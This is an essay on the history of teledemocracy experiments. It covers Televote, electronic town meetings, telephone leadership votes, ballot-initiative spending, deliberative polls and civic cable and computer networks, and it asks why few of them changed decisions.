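The Los Angeles comparison is not much evidence, because it covers only four measures in one election. The random sample was also somewhat lucky to match the voters so closely, since it included residents who may not have voted. But the comparison is stronger than one between two polls, because it used a real vote as its standard.

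In the first Hawaii Televote, about 15 per cent of the randomly selected sample phoned in their answers without a reminder, and they were disproportionately well-educated white men. Staff had to ring the others, often more than once. If they had stopped at the first 15 per cent, the result would have been something like a phone-in poll, despite the random selection.

### Busy lines in Honolulu and a dial in Alaska

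Even people who wanted to answer often could not. The Honolulu Electronic Town Meeting of 1982 was a month-long discussion of President Reagan's economic policies and how Hawaii should raise and spend its money. Volunteers ran it on donated airtime, and the two main newspapers printed the questionnaire. Three half-hour television programmes used comedy sketches to explain the arguments. Jim Dator, the professor who produced them, describes in *The Honolulu Electronic Town Meeting* (1983) how he briefed a troupe of improvising actors, recorded their ideas and corrected the errors before they performed.

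The programmes shared four telephone lines, and each programme took an average of 125 calls, or about one call a minute on every line for half an hour. Some callers wanted to keep talking after they had answered the questions. Dator estimated that only about 10 per cent of those who tried got through. Engaged lines can bias a poll towards people with the time and patience to keep redialling, although they would not if they turned callers away at random. The organisers also had a random sample, so they did not depend on the calls to measure opinion in Honolulu.

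The broadcasters also had some control over what the public heard. A programme director at the cable company cut a state representative and a Marxist from a documentary made for the town meeting. She felt the representative was promoting herself. The Marxist had said only a war would end the economic crisis.

Alaska's transport department had more money and a more careful design. Its Television Town Meeting in 1980 visited seven towns and cities over ten days to ask how the state should spend its transport budget. It gave the audience three ways to respond:

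- A randomly selected group voted from home by telephone, and a computer had the totals in two to four minutes.
- Another randomly selected group sat together in a hall with hand-held dials, and the totals took three or four seconds.
- Everyone else could phone in with a question or comment, and those who did not get on air could ask for a written reply.

This division of labour was sensible because the open lines collected points that nobody had thought to ask about, and the department did not have to treat the number of calls as a measure of opinion. Around 95,000 people watched and more than 4,000 took part. Nearly half of the viewers had never been to a public hearing.

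But the participants were far better educated than the population. In Anchorage 80 per cent had been to college, and in Juneau, the state capital, 87 per cent had. The department had invited randomly selected people, but those with less education seem to have declined more often. If the department had wanted to know whether to improve the buses, it would probably have heard too little from the people who rode them.

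### When the phone vote failed

A few lost calls do more harm to an election than to a poll. In June 1992 the Liberal Party of Nova Scotia, in Canada, became the first party there to choose its leader by telephone. Each candidate had a separate 900 number. Members called their chosen candidate's number and keyed in an eight-digit personal identification number (PIN), after which they were supposed to hear a message thanking them for their vote.

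The phone voting system broke down during the first ballot on 6 June. Many members could not get through, and many who did heard no confirmation, so they could not tell whether they had voted. Preyra reports in *Tele-Conventions and Party Democracy* that about 10,000 calls in 18 minutes overloaded the system. That is about 33,000 calls an hour, and the telephone company had promised that it could handle 78,000. The party had no way to check that promise. According to MacKay (1992), who managed a computer network in Halifax at the time, the party also had no backup because the company had persuaded it that none was necessary.

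Then someone with a radio scanner overheard partial results in a mobile phone conversation, and the results reached the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation. The company said the figures were only counts of attempted calls. But each candidate had a separate phone number, so the counts roughly showed the votes, and Preyra notes that the eventual first-ballot result was remarkably similar. The leak may also have influenced that result, since members now knew who was ahead.

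The party tried again two weeks later. This time 150 of the telephone company's employees tested the system first, and paper ballots were ready in case it failed. The vote worked, and John Savage won on the second ballot by 377 votes. Officials could not account for ten PINs and had given six people two PINs each, but these errors were far too few to change the outcome. Independent auditors watched the count, but they had to trust the telephone company because the phone vote left no paper ballots to recount.

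Self-selection is less of a problem in a vote like this than in a poll. The party gave each member the right to one vote under rules they knew beforehand, and those who voted decided the matter. It did not claim to be estimating what all its members thought. Who voted still matters, though. Of 16,687 eligible members, 45 per cent registered, paying $25 to vote from home or $45 to vote at the convention. Voting from home helped people who found it hard to travel, but the electorate became older. A survey that Preyra cites found that young people's share of the vote fell from 14.5 per cent at the 1986 convention to 5.7 per cent, while retired people's share rose from 6.7 to 22.9 per cent.

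Three other Canadian parties had held telephone votes by 1996. Carty reports in *Televoting for Canadians* that those in British Columbia and Saskatchewan went smoothly, but Alberta's Liberals had to suspend theirs temporarily to clear the lines. In Nova Scotia, 90 per cent of the voters wanted to use the method again. In British Columbia, about 54 per cent of the Liberals who had voted by phone agreed that the system could not ensure callers were entitled to vote, so someone could buy up PINs and cast many votes. The telephone company that ran the Nova Scotia vote helped pay for the British Columbia survey, although Carty says it did not influence the research. The surveys also reached people who had managed to vote, and those who had not were more doubtful.

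### Would direct votes weaken organised money?

Georges thought direct votes would give lobbyists more influence over government, while Perot's supporters expected the opposite. He looked for evidence in California, where citizens had voted on more than 200 ballot initiatives since 1912. In 1988 and again in 1990, campaigners spent about $125 million on these votes, more than all special interests spent lobbying the state's legislators on everything else. Businesses had supplied over 80 per cent of the money in the 18 most expensive campaigns since 1956. In a study of 72 ballot questions from 1976 to 1982, the side that spent more won nearly 80 per cent of the time.

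Georges's most striking case is a proposed tax on oil companies in 1980. Five months before the vote, 66 per cent of people supported it. Oil companies then spent more than $5 million, about 100 times as much as the other side, and 44 per cent voted for it. Georges argued that it is often easier to mislead millions of busy voters than to buy their representatives, because an environmental group can answer a false claim in front of a few legislators but cannot afford to answer it on television.

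The 80 per cent figure overstates what money can do, because donors may back the side already likely to win. In most of Georges's examples, companies defeated a proposal, so they are better evidence that money can block a change than that it can pass one. He was also writing about ballots that followed months of campaigning. A vote on the night of a broadcast would leave less time for advertising, but an organised group could more easily flood the phone lines with its supporters.

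One of his examples, the 1982 beverage container measure, was also on the Los Angeles Televote. Early polls showed two-to-one support for it. Drinks companies and their allies spent $6 million opposing it. Their advertisements featured a Boy Scout worried about his local recycling centre and a group of "citizens" from Oregon, four of whom worked for a beer distributor. The measure lost by 56 to 44 per cent. The Televote's random sample came within two points of the Los Angeles vote, so it measured opinion accurately, but the advertising had probably already changed that opinion.

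The teledemocrats responded by proposing to give a random sample of the public control over more of the process. Becker accepted that ballot initiatives were in "justifiable disrepute", and blamed the self-selected groups that decided what went on the ballot. He proposed that about 384 people, enough for a margin of error of 5 points, study an issue for several months and then write the question for everyone else to vote on. Broadcasts, meetings and websites would bring the wider public into the discussion. He thought a representative group would write proposals that most people could support.

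This would deal with the objection to Perot's "we", since no president or company would choose the options. It would also stop an industry from putting a decoy measure on the ballot to confuse voters, as Georges says California companies did. It would do much less to counter advertising. Two-thirds of the public already supported the oil tax, but it still lost. Becker's 384 people would have had months to examine the companies' claims, but the millions voting on their proposal would still have seen the commercials.

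A random sample also excludes almost everybody. Arterton criticised Televote for this, and Slaton complained that he faulted open projects for being unrepresentative and representative ones for not being open. Her frustration is understandable, but both criticisms are correct, and organisers who consult the public, including AI companies, still have to choose a design. Alaska's compromise, which used open lines for comments and a chosen sample for the count, is probably the best of these, provided the organisers pay someone to keep ringing the people who did not answer.

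## Did information and time to think change what people said?

Televote was a poll that gave people facts, opposing arguments and several days to think before they answered by telephone. A random sample does much to solve the problem of who answers a poll, but an ordinary pollster still records whatever people think when the phone rings, including opinions they have only just formed. Televote's organisers wanted to know what people would say once they had learned something about the issue. In their best experiment, informed people were far less likely to be undecided and much more likely to reject what the government was offering, while support for most of the options changed fairly little.

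### How Televote worked

The psychologist Vincent Campbell devised Televote in 1973 to give parents and students a say in how San Jose, California, ran its public schools. They helped his staff choose the issues, and the staff researched the facts and the arguments on each side. Anyone could register by post, telephone or the schools' internal mail, and then received a personal number and detailed information on each issue. After several days to think, voters rang a hotline and either told an operator their answers or dialled them into a machine connected to a computer.

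Campbell held nine votes during the 1973–74 school year. About 5,500 people registered, and about 15 per cent of them (roughly 825) voted in any one round. Ethnic minorities were heavily underrepresented, even though the staff had sent Mexican-American families the material in both Spanish and English. Slaton reports that 95 per cent of Televoters were interested in taking part again, and that 73 per cent of a random sample of those registered would have paid for the system. Because all these people had volunteered, Campbell could show that some parents were willing to study an issue before voting, but he could not tell what other parents would have said.

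In 1978 Becker, Slaton and their colleague Richard Chadwick redesigned Televote at the University of Hawaii. In an interview with the Context Institute, Becker said that people in power had long excused themselves for ignoring the public's wishes by calling the public ill-informed. He wanted to inform people and then ask them. The new version went like this:

1. Staff rang random telephone numbers until about 550 people had agreed to take part. Between 50 and 65 per cent of those eligible usually said yes.
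2. Each person received a brochure containing undisputed facts, several possible policies, and arguments for and against them.
3. The participants had between one and three weeks to read it, think about it and discuss it with family and friends.
4. Staff rang back for the answers, several times if necessary, until they had about 400.

The brochure could easily have turned the poll into propaganda, so the team gave opposing arguments almost exactly the same number of words, showed drafts to supporters of each policy and asked a polling firm to check the questions. These were sensible precautions, but equal space can make a weak argument look stronger than it is, and the team could not decide which facts were relevant by counting words.

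### A rise from 39 to 86 per cent

The first Hawaii Televote appeared to show a huge change of opinion. It asked whether the state constitution should let voters propose laws by petition, a power called the initiative. A Honolulu newspaper had already published two ordinary polls on the subject that year. The table's last column leaves out people who were uncertain or did not reply.

| Poll in 1978 | In favour | Opposed | Uncertain or no reply | In favour, among those with an opinion |
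|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, no explanation | 39% | 7% | 54% | 85% |
| April, short explanation | 53% | 18.5% | 28.5% | 74% |
| July, Televote | 86% | 14% | not offered | 86% |

Support seems to have more than doubled between January and July, but the team had forgotten to give people an "undecided" box, as Slaton acknowledges. Among people with an opinion, support was already 85 per cent in January, so the Televote is no evidence that the brochure won anyone over to the initiative. The brochure may have helped people make up their minds, or the missing box may have made them choose.

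The more detailed answers are better evidence that people thought about the issue. About three-quarters of participants wanted petitions to require signatures from every island, even though roughly 80 per cent of participants lived on Oahu, which could otherwise have outvoted the other islands. The newspaper polls had not asked about this safeguard.

The problem with the second Televote, on how Hawaii should choose its judges, was that opinions may have changed for reasons other than information. Support for electing judges fell from 37 per cent in January to 29 per cent in April and 17 per cent in the summer Televote. In January, election was the only option that gave voters a say. The April poll added a commission whose choices voters would review periodically, and many people probably switched to that. The fall between April and the summer is better evidence that information mattered,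 but a constitutional convention had been debating the subject in the meantime.

### The transport experiment of 1980

The Hawaii team ran an ordinary telephone poll alongside their sixth Televote and asked the same questions in both. The questions concerned a long quarrel over Honolulu's traffic. The mayor wanted a rapid transit line called HART, and the governor wanted a freeway through the mountains. More than 400 Oahu residents answered the ordinary poll on the spot. For the Televote, another 400 or so first received a brochure that compared costs and beneficiaries and set out the arguments. One was that the freeway would cut travel times across the island but could bring urban development to the quieter windward side.

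| Answer | Telephone poll | Televote | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **City's plans** | | | |
| More buses | 44% | 48% | +4 |
| HART | 30% | 33% | +3 |
| Neither | 7% | 15% | +8 |
| Don't know | 19% | 4% | −15 |
| **State's plans** | | | |
| Six-lane freeway | 30% | 38% | +8 |
| Four-lane freeway | 29% | 17% | −12 |
| Neither | 19% | 37% | +18 |
| Don't know | 22% | 7% | −15 |

Slaton concluded that information rarely changes the views of people who have made up their minds after years of public argument, but led the undecided to reject the options offered. The figures for buses and HART fit this conclusion well. With samples of about 400, differences of up to 7 points could easily be due to chance.

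The freeway figures fit less well. The share rejecting both freeways rose by 18 points while the undecided share fell by only 15, so undecided people switching cannot account for all the new opposition. Support for the four-lane freeway also fell by more than chance would explain. One likely reason is that the brochure described the six-lane version as the same route with two extra lanes for buses and car pools, which gave people who accepted a freeway a reason to prefer the larger one.

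A governor deciding whether to build would have seen very different levels of support in the two polls. In the ordinary poll, supporters of some kind of freeway outnumbered opponents of both by about three to one. In the Televote, the ratio was three to two. It would have been a serious mistake here to assume, as politicians often do, that undecided people would split much like everyone else.

But the two groups contained different people, so the experiment did not record anyone changing their mind. The comparison is valid only if the two samples were alike at the start, and a Televote took far more effort. In Hawaii, 68 to 74 per cent of those who signed up usually finished, and people with no opinion about traffic may have been the most likely to give up.

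If the brochure had changed nothing and undecided people had dropped out until their share of the sample fell from 22 to 7 per cent, every other answer would have grown in proportion. The share rejecting both freeways would have risen from 19 to about 23 per cent, and support for the four-lane freeway from 29 to about 35. Instead, rejection rose to 37 per cent and four-lane support fell to 17. Dropouts could therefore explain much of the fall in "don't know" answers, but to explain the rise in opposition they would also have to differ in other ways from the people who stayed.

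The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the facts, the arguments, the extra time and the conversations. To do that, the team would have needed more groups, such as one that read the brochure and answered immediately. Reading probably mattered more than talking. In two Televotes on health in 1985, 77 and 65 per cent of participants said they had read everything, but only about half had discussed it with anyone, most often a spouse.

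Planners in the mayor's office had supplied data for the brochure and expected it to persuade people to support HART. It did not, which is modest evidence that the team kept its sponsor's preferences out of the text.

### Who chose the options?

Critics of the first two Televotes complained that university researchers were setting the public's agenda. The team thought this criticism had merit, so in autumn 1978 it asked people what the state legislature should work on. The staff gave them a list of 59 issues collected from earlier polls, campaign leaflets, letters to newspapers, students and community groups. Participants could tick as many as they liked, mark the five most important and add their own.

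Testing high school students' reading and writing was the top issue, with 78 per cent. This astonished the organisers, who had expected crime to do well but had heard little public discussion of school tests. Two proposals on crime came next, with 73 and 72 per cent. No issue about the structure of government reached the top ten, although the team had devoted its first two Televotes to that subject.

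When the team ran a full Televote on school tests, participants were more divided than the earlier result had suggested. A third wanted tests only to find students' weak spots, and another 5 per cent opposed them entirely. The 78 per cent had agreed that legislators should deal with the issue, not that students should have to pass an exam to graduate.

People also seem more willing to take part when they care about the subject. In 1985, 58 per cent of those asked agreed to join a Televote about the rights of parents and children. In Waimanalo, a poorer and less educated community, nearly 75 per cent agreed to join one about the future of the local health clinic.

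The answers people are offered matter as much as the issues they are asked about. New Zealand's Televote described four futures for the country, each broadly favouring one of large-scale growth, private enterprise, small-scale living or modern technology. Participants could pick one or build their own from statements in all four. Building one took longer, but 29 per cent did so, more than chose any single ready-made future. They were no better educated than the other participants.

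If the organisers had offered only the four scenarios, these people would have had to choose one, and at least one scenario would have looked more popular than it was. The organisers still kept some control of the agenda, because the building blocks came from the official scenarios and people had no way to describe a future that the government's planners had not imagined.

### Fishkin's deliberative poll

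James Fishkin objected to phone-in votes because the callers were unrepresentative and had little information or chance to hear other views. In his 1992 article in The American Prospect, he proposed to correct both faults with a deliberative poll, in which organizers give a random sample of people balanced information, let them discuss it and then ask for their opinions. The poll is meant to estimate what people would think if they had a good opportunity to consider the issue, whereas an ordinary poll records what they think, however little attention they have paid.

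He also offered an explanation for why most people do not study politics. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, so a voter gains almost nothing by spending a weekend reading about tax. Someone about to question presidential candidates on national television has a much better reason to prepare.

Becker points out that Televote gave participants up to three weeks, while Fishkin's deliberative poll gave them two or three days. But people discussing a Televote brochure at home were likely to talk to someone of similar background, whereas Fishkin put strangers in a room together. Even so, openDemocracy's *Deliberative polling pros and cons* praised the deliberative poll's sampling but argued that it allowed too little time for face-to-face discussion.

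Fishkin hoped to open the 1992 presidential primaries with a deliberative poll, but the funding fell through. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes the first one, held in Manchester, England, in April 1994, where 301 people discussed crime.

The American event, the National Issues Convention, brought 459 people to the University of Texas at Austin in January 1996 and cost about $3.5 million. According to Participedia, 72 per cent of the people recruiters contacted gave an interview and half of those travelled to Austin, so 36 per cent of the original sample took part. That rate is within the usual range for a Hawaii Televote and below the 54 per cent in New Zealand.

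Delegates spent up to a dozen hours discussing foreign policy, the economy and the family in small moderated groups. They then questioned Vice President Al Gore and four Republican candidates on public television. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Poll Shows Power Of a Little Information* quotes a school principal who arrived thinking a flat tax, a single rate for everyone, was the answer and left thinking it was "too good to be true".

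### Did the weekend in Austin change minds?

Most overall results hardly changed. Pew Research Center's *Volatility Still to Come in New Hampshire*, written a few weeks later, compared delegates' answers before and after the convention.

| Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Economic pressure, not values, is the family's biggest problem | 35% | 51% |
| Officials care what I think | 41% | 60% |
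| The North American free trade agreement was a mistake | 45% | 52% |
| Oppose slowing the growth of Medicare spending | 56% | 55% |
| Foreign policy should put the US economy first | 73% | 73% |

Answers to 61 of the 81 questions essentially did not change. Answers to the other 20 changed by a statistically significant amount, but on 13 of these questions, people only became surer of the view they already held. The balance of opinion shifted on the remaining seven. At the usual threshold for significance, about four of 81 questions would show a significant change by chance alone.

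Pew concluded that ordinary polls had measured public opinion well. It attributed much of the change in delegates' views to meeting people unlike themselves, and thought that cheaper methods could have revealed the weak support for a flat tax. Pew was itself a polling organisation, but the figures support its conclusion about polls. If people keep their views on Medicare after a weekend of argument, politicians have good reason to take them seriously.

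Its distinction between deliberation and meeting people is less convincing. A Forest Service employee from Colorado told the Monitor that he had changed his opinion about small businesses after hearing a woman in his group describe running one. He learned something relevant from somebody who knew about it, which is surely part of the purpose of discussion.

Opinions moved much further in a 1998 deliberative poll on energy in Houston. UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998) reports that most participants arrived unwilling to pay anything extra for renewable electricity. By the end, a majority said they would pay at least $6.50 more a month. People had probably thought less about power generation than about Medicare, so they had more to learn. Their answers were also stated intentions, given before they had received a bill.

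A group's overall ratings can stay the same even when individual opinions change a lot. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla rate a policy 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. After a discussion, Ann rates it 5, Ben rates it 2 and Carla still rates it 8. The average and spread are the same as before, so comparing them would not reveal that two of the three people changed their minds.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measured this kind of reshuffling with a statistic called Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of people and checks whether the one who was more favourable before is still more favourable afterwards:

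tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) ÷ all pairs

In the example, one of the three pairs has reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. If no pair had reversed, tau would be 1.

They applied it to two large online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta, one of them about generative AI. The organisers had randomly assigned people either to deliberate or only to answer the surveys, a much stronger design than the one in Hawaii. Deliberation lowered tau on 97 per cent of the questions in one poll and 93 per cent in the other. The opinions of people who deliberated became more alike on some issues and further apart on others, whereas those of people who only answered surveys consistently became more alike.

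This is good evidence that deliberation changes individual answers, even when the totals barely change. It is weaker evidence that people reasoned well, because careless answers would also lower tau. In a separate event with American colleges, the same researchers found that groups moved further towards the positions their members spoke up for when those members justified them better. New information had no comparable effect. The event had no control group, so it cannot show that the justifications caused the shift.

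### Do the changes last?

The best long-term test is America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to a Dallas hotel in September 2019 to discuss five national issues over a weekend. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending. Republicans' and Democrats' average positions moved closer on 20 of the 26 proposals that had sharply divided them. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) also found that supporters of each party became much less hostile to the other.

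*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed up with the participants ten months later. It combined the answers on those 26 proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
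| All five issues | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Participants had moved left on immigration and right on the economy, but after ten months about 70 per cent of the change on immigration had disappeared, as had more than 80 per cent of the change on foreign policy and the economy. The weekend appears to have had no lasting effect on policy views compared with the control group. Its effect on behaviour lasted longer. A year later, participants still differed from the control group in their voting, which the researchers attribute to greater engagement with politics.

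A later event on election rules had more durable results. Support for restoring the vote to people released from prison was 50 per cent before the discussions, 65 per cent just after and 58 per cent three months later, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters at the polls went from 49 to 72 and then to 59 per cent. Roughly half of each change survived. But the lab reported proposals on which the change had lasted, so these figures probably overstate how durable the average effect was. Participants also had much less time to forget, three months rather than ten.

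Fishkin and his colleagues do not think that fading opinions undermine a deliberative poll. Its purpose is to find out what people recommend while the arguments are fresh, and participants drift back once they return to their usual friends and news. That is a reasonable defence of the poll as advice, since a jury's verdict does not become worthless when the jurors forget the evidence. It is less useful to a politician who follows the advice and then faces voters, most of whom never heard the arguments, while the few hundred who did have since changed their minds back.

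## Why did so few of the experiments last or change decisions?

Most of the experiments changed few decisions, mainly because nobody with the power to decide had agreed in advance to use the results. The civic projects usually had a sponsor who wanted to hear from the public, but the final decision belonged to a legislature, cabinet or mayor who had made no such commitment. QUBE ended because of a company's debts, and Cybersyn because of a military coup. The few experiments that lasted became part of the routine work of a council or legislature.

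### Arterton's eleven criteria

F. Christopher Arterton made a systematic comparison of thirteen projects in *Teledemocracy* (1987). Their organisers all wanted more people to take part and tried not to take sides on the issues. His eleven criteria fall into four groups:

- Who takes part: how many people are able to (access), what share of them do (reach), how many ways in they have, and whether they act as individuals or through organised groups.
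- What it asks of them: money and effort, and how far they have to find opportunities and information for themselves.
- What power they have: control over the agenda, and direct influence on policy, which he called effectiveness.
- What remains afterwards: how long the project runs, what people learn about the subject, and whether they become more skilled and confident in politics generally.

Arterton concluded that teledemocracy could improve democracy but would not transform it. He thought cable television meetings in Reading, Pennsylvania, and teleconferences in Alaska had made officials more accountable. But every project had largely failed to reach the poor and the less educated, and he judged the Hawaii Televotes' effect on policy "almost nonexistent".

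Slaton, who quotes Arterton's book at length to refute it, complained that he had held the projects to a standard their organisers never claimed to meet. None of the organisers had proposed that everyone should vote on everything. Arterton defined teledemocracy as an aid to representatives, but marked projects down when they did not involve every citizen or control policy directly. He calculated, for example, that only 36 per cent of the people Televote contacted had finished, about the same as turnout in a congressional election. Slaton replied that the figure had been as high as 54 per cent, and that a random sample was never supposed to include everybody.

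She had helped design Televote, so she was not a neutral reader, but an outsider made a similar complaint about Arterton's next book, *The Electronic Commonwealth*, written with Jeffrey Abramson and Gary Orren. In a law review essay of the same title, Everts (1989) argued that the three worried so much about the dangers of direct participation that they neglected the problems with existing forms of participation.

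Slaton is right about reach, but less convincing about effectiveness. By her own description, the large projects she studied all linked citizens to planners and policymakers, so it is fair to ask whether the policymakers did anything. Arterton checked this poorly. According to Slaton, he asked two of the Hawaii governor's staff whether they had heard of the results, and they had not. Her own test is too generous. She compares looking for immediate effects to planting a cherry tree and coming back the next day for fruit. Waiting a few years is reasonable, but without a time limit, any later change in the right direction can count as Televote's success.

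### What officials did with the Televotes

| Televote | What the public said | What those in power did |
|---|---|---|
| San Jose schools, 1973–74 | Nine votes on school issues | Apparently took some account of the results on four of seven issues already on their agenda |
| Hawaii, citizens' initiative, 1978 | 86% wanted voters to be able to propose laws | The constitutional convention rejected it |
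| Hawaii, choice of judges, 1978 | 50% wanted a commission to choose and voters to review its choices | The convention adopted a commission without the voters' review |
| Hawaii, priorities for the legislature, 1978 | Ranked 59 issues | Two legislators returned the questionnaire |
| Honolulu transport, 1980 | No plan won a majority | The mayor ignored the result |
| New Zealand's future, 1981 | Most rejected both all-out growth and a return to nature | The government abolished the sponsoring commission the next year |

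In San Jose, no issue that students, parents or the Televote staff raised had any tangible effect on school policy. Televote results seem to have helped only when officials were already about to make a decision, and even then some officials may just have welcomed support for what they already planned.

The Hawaii convention is the best-documented case, because the Televote team had an office in the building and surveyed the delegates afterwards. Half of them, 51 people, replied, and 85 per cent of those called the Televote very or somewhat useful. That figure is probably too high, because delegates who had ignored the Televote were probably less likely to reply. Respondents most often said that it had reinforced opinions they already held, or that they had used it in debate or to bargain with other delegates, which suggests that politicians can find a poll useful without changing their minds.

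A majority of delegates had agreed before the convention opened to keep reform to a minimum. They met in private, and the local CBS station filmed some of them arriving at an unannounced Sunday meeting and refusing to answer questions. Arterton and his co-authors defended the delegates' right to decide for themselves, arguing that a convention that only recorded majority opinion would be pointless. That is a good argument for letting delegates vote against the public after an open debate, but it does little to justify settling the matter in private.

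The Televote team lost its university funding because of the publicity. According to Slaton, the university's vice-president for academic affairs told Becker that state officials had called to complain about the university "getting involved in politics". The vice-president promised continued moral support but stopped paying for graduate assistants, printing and postage.

The state Senate passed bills for a limited version of the initiative in many later sessions, but committee chairmen in the House blocked them. Two of those chairmen lost their seats. Slaton gives Televote some of the credit for keeping the issue alive, along with activists and the media. Twelve years after the convention, however, Hawaii still had no statewide initiative.

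Honolulu's mayor dropped the transport Televote as soon as he saw that its results did not support his transit line. The city and the state were still arguing in 1990, and neither had carried out its plan.

New Zealand's National Party government favoured rapid growth and big business, so it had little reason to like the Televoters' choices. That may be why it closed the Commission for the Future, although it may have had other reasons. Labour won power in 1984, and New Zealanders remember its government mainly for deregulating the economy and selling state companies. Only 12 per cent of the Televoters had picked the private-enterprise future, so it is hard to accept the view of Brian Murphy, one of the Televote researchers, that Labour followed the path most of them had chosen.

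### Alternatives for Washington

Alternatives for Washington was a much larger attempt to plan a state's future with its citizens. Governor Dan Evans launched it in the mid-1970s, and it ran for two years. In the first year, people considered possible futures for Washington State and the policies each would need, and in the second they weighed the policies' advantages and drawbacks.

The organisers picked a task force of 150 people from 4,000 nominees to oversee the work. About 2,500 citizens answered a three-round Delphi questionnaire, and people at ten regional conferences monitored the task force to keep it in touch with the public. Newspapers described eleven possible futures, and more than 26,000 readers sent in their preferences. Staff also put the questions to a random sample of 6,000 people, and two-thirds answered. In all, more than 60,000 people took part.

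This design avoided the worst faults of phone-in polls, but it gave lawmakers no role. Legislators were already at odds with Evans, and they were either aloof or openly hostile. When Evans did not run for a fourth term, his successor did not support the project either. A governor's backing was enough to recruit thousands of people, but it probably also made the project look like his personal project, which his rivals could safely ignore.

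Arterton found that many of the recommendations still entered state policy later, and that several conservation measures passed after participants had discussed them. Some of these measures would surely have passed anyway, since environmental laws were popular across the United States in the 1970s. People who had met through the project also stayed active in planning and local politics.

### Reading and Alaska

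In Reading, people could question the mayor and council on live television. New York University set up the two-way cable system in 1976 so that elderly and housebound residents, who could not get to public hearings, could talk to city officials. The system worked so well that the city began to broadcast all its budget hearings. Residents could telephone from home or go to a neighbourhood centre with a camera, where a split screen showed them alongside the officials. Budget hearings had usually drawn two or three people, but more than fifty took part in the first one on cable.

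Fifty people is still a tiny share of a city of nearly 80,000, but one caller's report that a street floods every spring is useful even if nobody else calls.

Arterton found that the conversation improved with practice. At first callers asked about services the city did not provide, but later they knew which department did what and asked follow-up questions. Council members who had exposed gaps in their own knowledge learned too. By 1990 the mayor and at least one councillor were talking with the public every week. It helped that a mayor had come to office as a strong supporter of the system.

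Alaska's Legislative Teleconference Network solved a problem for the legislators themselves. Alaskans complained that the capital, Juneau, was too remote for them to attend hearings, and legislators from the surrounding region feared the state would move the capital. After an experimental broadcast hearing went well in 1977, oil revenue paid for local centres, eventually more than sixty, from which people could speak to committees.

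Between 1981 and 1984, the number of teleconferences rose from 412 to 715 a year, and total attendance rose from 8,745 to 17,661. Average attendance per teleconference rose only from about 21 to 25, so most of the growth in total attendance came from holding more teleconferences. In the 1984 sessions, demand exceeded the network's capacity, and the network's operator had to choose between users.

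Some legislators were displeased with the network, which brought more reporters to the capital. The House once suspended coverage of its hearings but resumed it when the Senate did not follow. Members had found the network useful for their own research, and they feared what voters would say if they took it away.

Both systems were part of hearings that officials had to hold anyway. People could speak directly to the officials and explain their views instead of only voting. An official can do little with an unfavorable poll except obey or ignore it. Someone who asks a question on live television expects an answer, and the official can give one without giving up control of the decision.

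This made both systems easier for politicians to accept, but it also meant that a council could listen politely to fifty people and then pass the budget it had planned. Steve Smith, who wrote about the Alaskan network in the 1980s, noted that nobody had studied whether the extra testimony changed the legislature's decisions. The evidence that these systems lasted and made officials more answerable is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they changed policy.

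### Santa Monica's electronic network

Santa Monica, California, opened its Public Electronic Network (PEN) in 1989. Residents could read city reports, write to officials and join public discussions from a home computer or one of 20 public terminals. A year later nearly 2,000 people had registered, but the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that only about 50 were actively contributing to discussions.

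Its best result came from some of the city's poorest residents. Homeless people used a public terminal to describe what they most needed, other users debated the idea, and the city set up a programme that gave them lockers, showers and somewhere to wash their clothes. The Pew Research Center has pointed out that they could also discuss other subjects without anyone knowing they were homeless. San Jose's parents and students, by contrast, had not got action on any issue they raised themselves. It helped that the homeless residents asked for something specific and fairly cheap, and could explain why they needed it.

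But a few aggressive users drove many others away. The Los Angeles Times' *Traffic Cops on the Information Superhighway* (1994) describes how these "flamers" attacked officials and fellow residents. Log-ons fell from a peak of about 7,000 a month to 5,000, made by some 500 users. In early 1993 the city threatened to close some forums, and after an outcry it appointed moderators for the most heated subjects, such as homelessness and rent control. The moderators sent back messages longer than about 400 words and limited each person to two a day on any one item. This encouraged some officials and quieter residents to return.

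The recovery did not last. By 1998 the city was again trying to revive PEN's dwindling discussions, and Feinstein (2015), a former councillor, wrote of PEN as something Santa Monica once had. He missed it because residents at a council meeting can address the council but can hardly respond to one another. PEN had been a permanent service with plenty of discussion, but officials who disliked the other participants could log off, which a councillor at a budget hearing cannot do.

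### Cost, apathy, resistance or design?

Cost explains the end of QUBE better than it explains the fate of the civic projects. The Hawaii projects ran on very little money, while Alaska's network must have cost far more, and it survived. The source of the money mattered more than the amount. A sponsor can withdraw a grant as soon as a project becomes awkward, but a city has to hold budget hearings every year, so it has to keep paying for them.

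Arterton, Abramson and Orren blamed low participation on a lack of interest in politics. Everts objected that they never documented this and overlooked evidence in their own book. In homes that received C-SPAN, a cable channel devoted to public affairs, 38 per cent watched it for at least an hour a month, which shows some interest in politics. Apathy may explain why PEN had so few regular contributors, but it cannot explain why legislators ignored 60,000 people who did take part. People who expect to be ignored also have a good reason not to participate.

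Becker blamed the powerful, predicting in a passage quoted by the Oxford Internet Institute that they would yield to teledemocracy only when they felt they were losing control. Hawaii and Washington fit this explanation well, as does Austria, where Mahrer and Krimmer (2005) found that the members of parliament responsible for introducing online participation opposed it. But some officials were willing to take part. Reading's council welcomed callers, and Hawaii's health department paid for three Televotes. Officials seem to have objected less to the public's questions than to its judgments, and most to judgments on their own powers, such as the one on Hawaii's initiative.

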